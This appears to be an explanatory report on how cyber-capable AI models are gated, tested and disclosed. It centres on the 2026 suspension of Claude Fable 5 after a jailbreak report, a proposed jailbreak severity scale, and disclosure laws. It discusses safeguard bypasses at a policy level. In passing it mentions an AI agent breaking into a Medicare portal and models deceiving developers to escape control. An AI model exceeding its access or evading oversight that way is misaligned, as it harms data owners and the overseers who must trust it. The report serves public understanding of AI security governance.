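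Redacting the bird flu papers could not have hidden the most widely reported fact, that such a virus was possible, and the dispute spread that fact to far more people than an ordinary virology paper would have reached. Redaction works better for software flaws, because there is an obvious recipient for the details and a fix usually ends the need for secrecy. The bird flu papers had no agreed list of recipients and no date after which the details would be harmless.

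### Vetted access to OpenAI's models

Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gives vetted security teams access to less restricted models. Members of its Red tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to find unknown flaws and develop exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

The Blue tier offers much less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported how often the models answered a set of higher-risk requests, including some about privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more control over a system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol available to the public answered 1.5% of them, and the Blue version for vetted defenders answered 2%.

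OpenAI was stricter still with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, vetted Daybreak participants got access first, and Sam Altman responded to other customers' frustration by apologising and promising broader access soon. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners, whom OpenAI called "alpha testers", would get the model's full hacking abilities.

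This arrangement protects the public as long as the company chooses trustworthy users and keeps the model on its own computers. It fails if a criminal steals an approved account, or if the company rejects people who need the model. A common complaint is that small open-source maintainers are left out. A volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies use, yet have no security team, no employer to vouch for them and no contact at OpenAI.

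OpenAI accepts part of this complaint. It notes that many critical projects depend on small teams with little time or money, and invites maintainers to register their interest in support. It has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months and lists maintainers among its priorities, along with water systems, electric grids, local governments and community banks. But registering interest doesn't guarantee admission, and a maintainer admitted to the Blue tier would still get far less than an alpha tester.

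Many maintainers also need help fixing bugs more than they need another source of bug reports. In June OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which helps projects fix the flaws found in their code. OpenAI said more than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including well-known ones such as cURL, Go and Python. Anthropic alone had reported flaws to hundreds of projects, so most maintainers who received such reports probably still had to manage without this programme.

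The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises a different objection in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It argues that a vendor's safeguards restrict only people who obey the rules. That goes too far, since safeguards probably stop some unskilled criminals, but the firm is right that professionals with written permission to test a system often meet refusals. It recommends tiered access with real accountability, which would require someone outside the vendor to be able to review its refusals.

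### Testing before release

A developer can also let officials or outside experts test a model before releasing it to the public. The testers can privately report a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and the developer can fix the problem before anyone can misuse it. This matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

Amodei wants such tests to be mandatory for the most capable models, but an executive order of 2 June 2026 made them voluntary in the United States. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, described the order to Congress in July. Asked what would happen if a laboratory did not volunteer, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit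 the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026), which may make them feel less free to decline.

Testers can't try everything that users will. Anthropic said that the American government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. If one in a thousand of 100 million users each spent an hour trying, the total would be 100,000 hours. Testing also settles little unless everyone has agreed beforehand which results should stop a release, and there was no such agreement when Anthropic released Fable 5.

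### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected defenders. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless questions about security. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

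On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, contacted the administration. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and written a report about it. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House consulted the National Security Agency, which thought Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

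The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the ban the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

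Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It believed no model could yet resist every jailbreak, and argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

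Engineers and officials negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

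### Was the finding minor?

Anthropic later said that all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, suspending Fable 5 did not take that ability away from anyone willing to download Kimi.

Outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She considered the results ordinary defensive work. In their open letter, security leaders also wrote that other American and Chinese models could do the same, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such findings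 into fully autonomous attacks.

However, Anthropic's first statement made the finding sound less serious than its later one did. On 12 June the company mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company may have learned more in between, and it still argued in the later statement that the finding was harmless. But readers of the first statement had no way to know that exploit code was involved.

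Accounts of the repair also differ. A US official told Axios that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be accurate, since strong safeguards can still need another change.

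The finding probably gave attackers little. Anthropic named the rival models that could match it, and Amazon, which knew the original result, was one of the partners reviewing the evidence. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different safeguards, so officials may have worried that a similar technique could be extended to unlock everything Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic said that nobody had found a jailbreak that broad, but nobody could prove that none existed.

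### Criteria for judging a jailbreak

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others then began drafting a common scale. The version that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can an attacker find out about it?

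The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, the assessment stops at level 0, no matter how broad or easy the technique is.

The draft illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would behave identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

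The first question makes much of the dispute measurable. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably be level 0, and officials could check this privately by giving the same code to other models and comparing the results. That would take far less time than two weeks of negotiation.

Like any measure of marginal risk, though, it depends on a changing baseline. As open-weight models improve, a jailbreak scores lower even if it helps criminals just as much as before. That is reasonable when deciding whether to suspend one model, but a lower score would not mean that hospitals were safer. On the fourth question, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero, so a researcher who publishes it may raise the finding's official severity.

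A company that scores its own model has an obvious reason to give it low scores. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA do the scoring instead. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, choose a proportionate response, and decide what the public can safely learn. The proposed criteria are similar, but also include whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also for long agent tasks. This process could have produced an agreed assessment in June, though outsiders would still have had to trust two government agencies.

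Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises its terms, which let anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic pays nothing for reports, the channel covers only hacking, and most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

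### What the public could check

Amazon's warning was a confidential report to government. Such reports let officials see details that would be dangerous to publish, and they can lead to a very fast response, in this case within a day. Confidential reports fail when officials misjudge them, because the people who could correct the mistake haven't seen the report.

| Stage | What the public could check | What it had to take on trust |
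|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June | The model's ordinary behaviour and Anthropic's published safety report | The full results of the government's tests |
| Suspension, 12 June | That both models were offline | Amazon's report and the government's reasons |
| Negotiations | Almost nothing | Whether the first repairs were adequate |
| Return, 1 July | How often the new filter blocked harmless work | The comparison with eight other models, and CAISI's results |

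The suspension made checking harder because outsiders could no longer run Fable 5. *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) noted that Amazon's paper was not public. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, which it has not published. He also said that, unlike an ordinary export licence, this kind of letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

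Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws were already known. If so, more openness would have carried little risk. The company could have named the flaws and published what each of the eight other models produced, while keeping the bypass secret. Anyone could then have tested the most important claim. For flaws without a fix, an independent reviewer could have run the same comparison in private and published only the totals.

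### Duties to tell the public and duties to tell officials

Laboratories began voluntarily publishing plans for managing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Newer laws make parts of this compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

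| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety plans, and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Similar plans and reports | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data and a list of the models concerned | Incident reports and, on request, technical documentation | "Without undue delay" |

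SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they report on a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders were involved in them. They can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Explained redactions are better than an unexplained gap, because readers know that something is missing and an investigator can later ask for the full text.

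Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, so the public could wait about a year to learn of an incident and still not know which company was involved. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but only if they go to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, not to a newspaper.

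The EU relies even more on officials. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model before releasing it. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

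None of these laws would clearly have forced OpenAI to report sooner that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm, such as serious damage to property, but the breach seems to have exposed only aggregate statistics. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to Californian, New York or European officials, since none of the three laws contains a general duty to tell the victim.

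SB 53 also differs from Anthropic's scale in how it treats information available elsewhere. It disregards information that people can find in similar form from a source other than an AI model. If a dangerous answer is available from a rival's chatbot but not from any book or website, the risk still counts under SB 53 but might score zero on Anthropic's scale. This avoids the moving baseline, because a company can't excuse its model by pointing to another company's.

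Reports to officials should cover details that attackers could use, such as an unpatched flaw or a working jailbreak. Public reports should cover facts that are of little use to attackers, including that an incident occurred, which company was responsible, what kind of harm resulted, and whether the problem has been fixed. A law could require the report to officials within days and the public one within a few months. The three laws handle reports to officials fairly well but let companies and agencies decide much of what the public is told, and both may prefer to avoid embarrassment.

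### Has Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models?

As of early December 2026, the US government had not banned or generally restricted American companies and individuals from using Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, said that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over the issue. The administration was discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose that they use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and a US government website had also used an Alibaba model.

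Some measures against Chinese AI developers can be mistaken for a ban on their models. Z.ai is on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to a foreign company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that no Chinese developer had been listed for distillation. Zhou also mentions procurement bans, which limit what public bodies buy.

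In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that warned of dependence on Chinese models and of their growing hacking capabilities. It cited public reports that someone had used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. If those reports are right, they are some of the clearest evidence so far of criminals using an open-weight model in a serious attack. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are already running.

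The administration has acted on computing power instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explained that American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

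The rule may slow the next generation of models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who thought the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all overseas computing power. Both predictions come from unnamed people, and Chinese developers may replace some of the lost power with Huawei chips.

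The only models that Washington has forced offline with export controls are two closed American ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One letter was enough because Anthropic controlled both models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The chip supply is one such chokepoint. Restricting it may delay GLM-5.5, but anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it.
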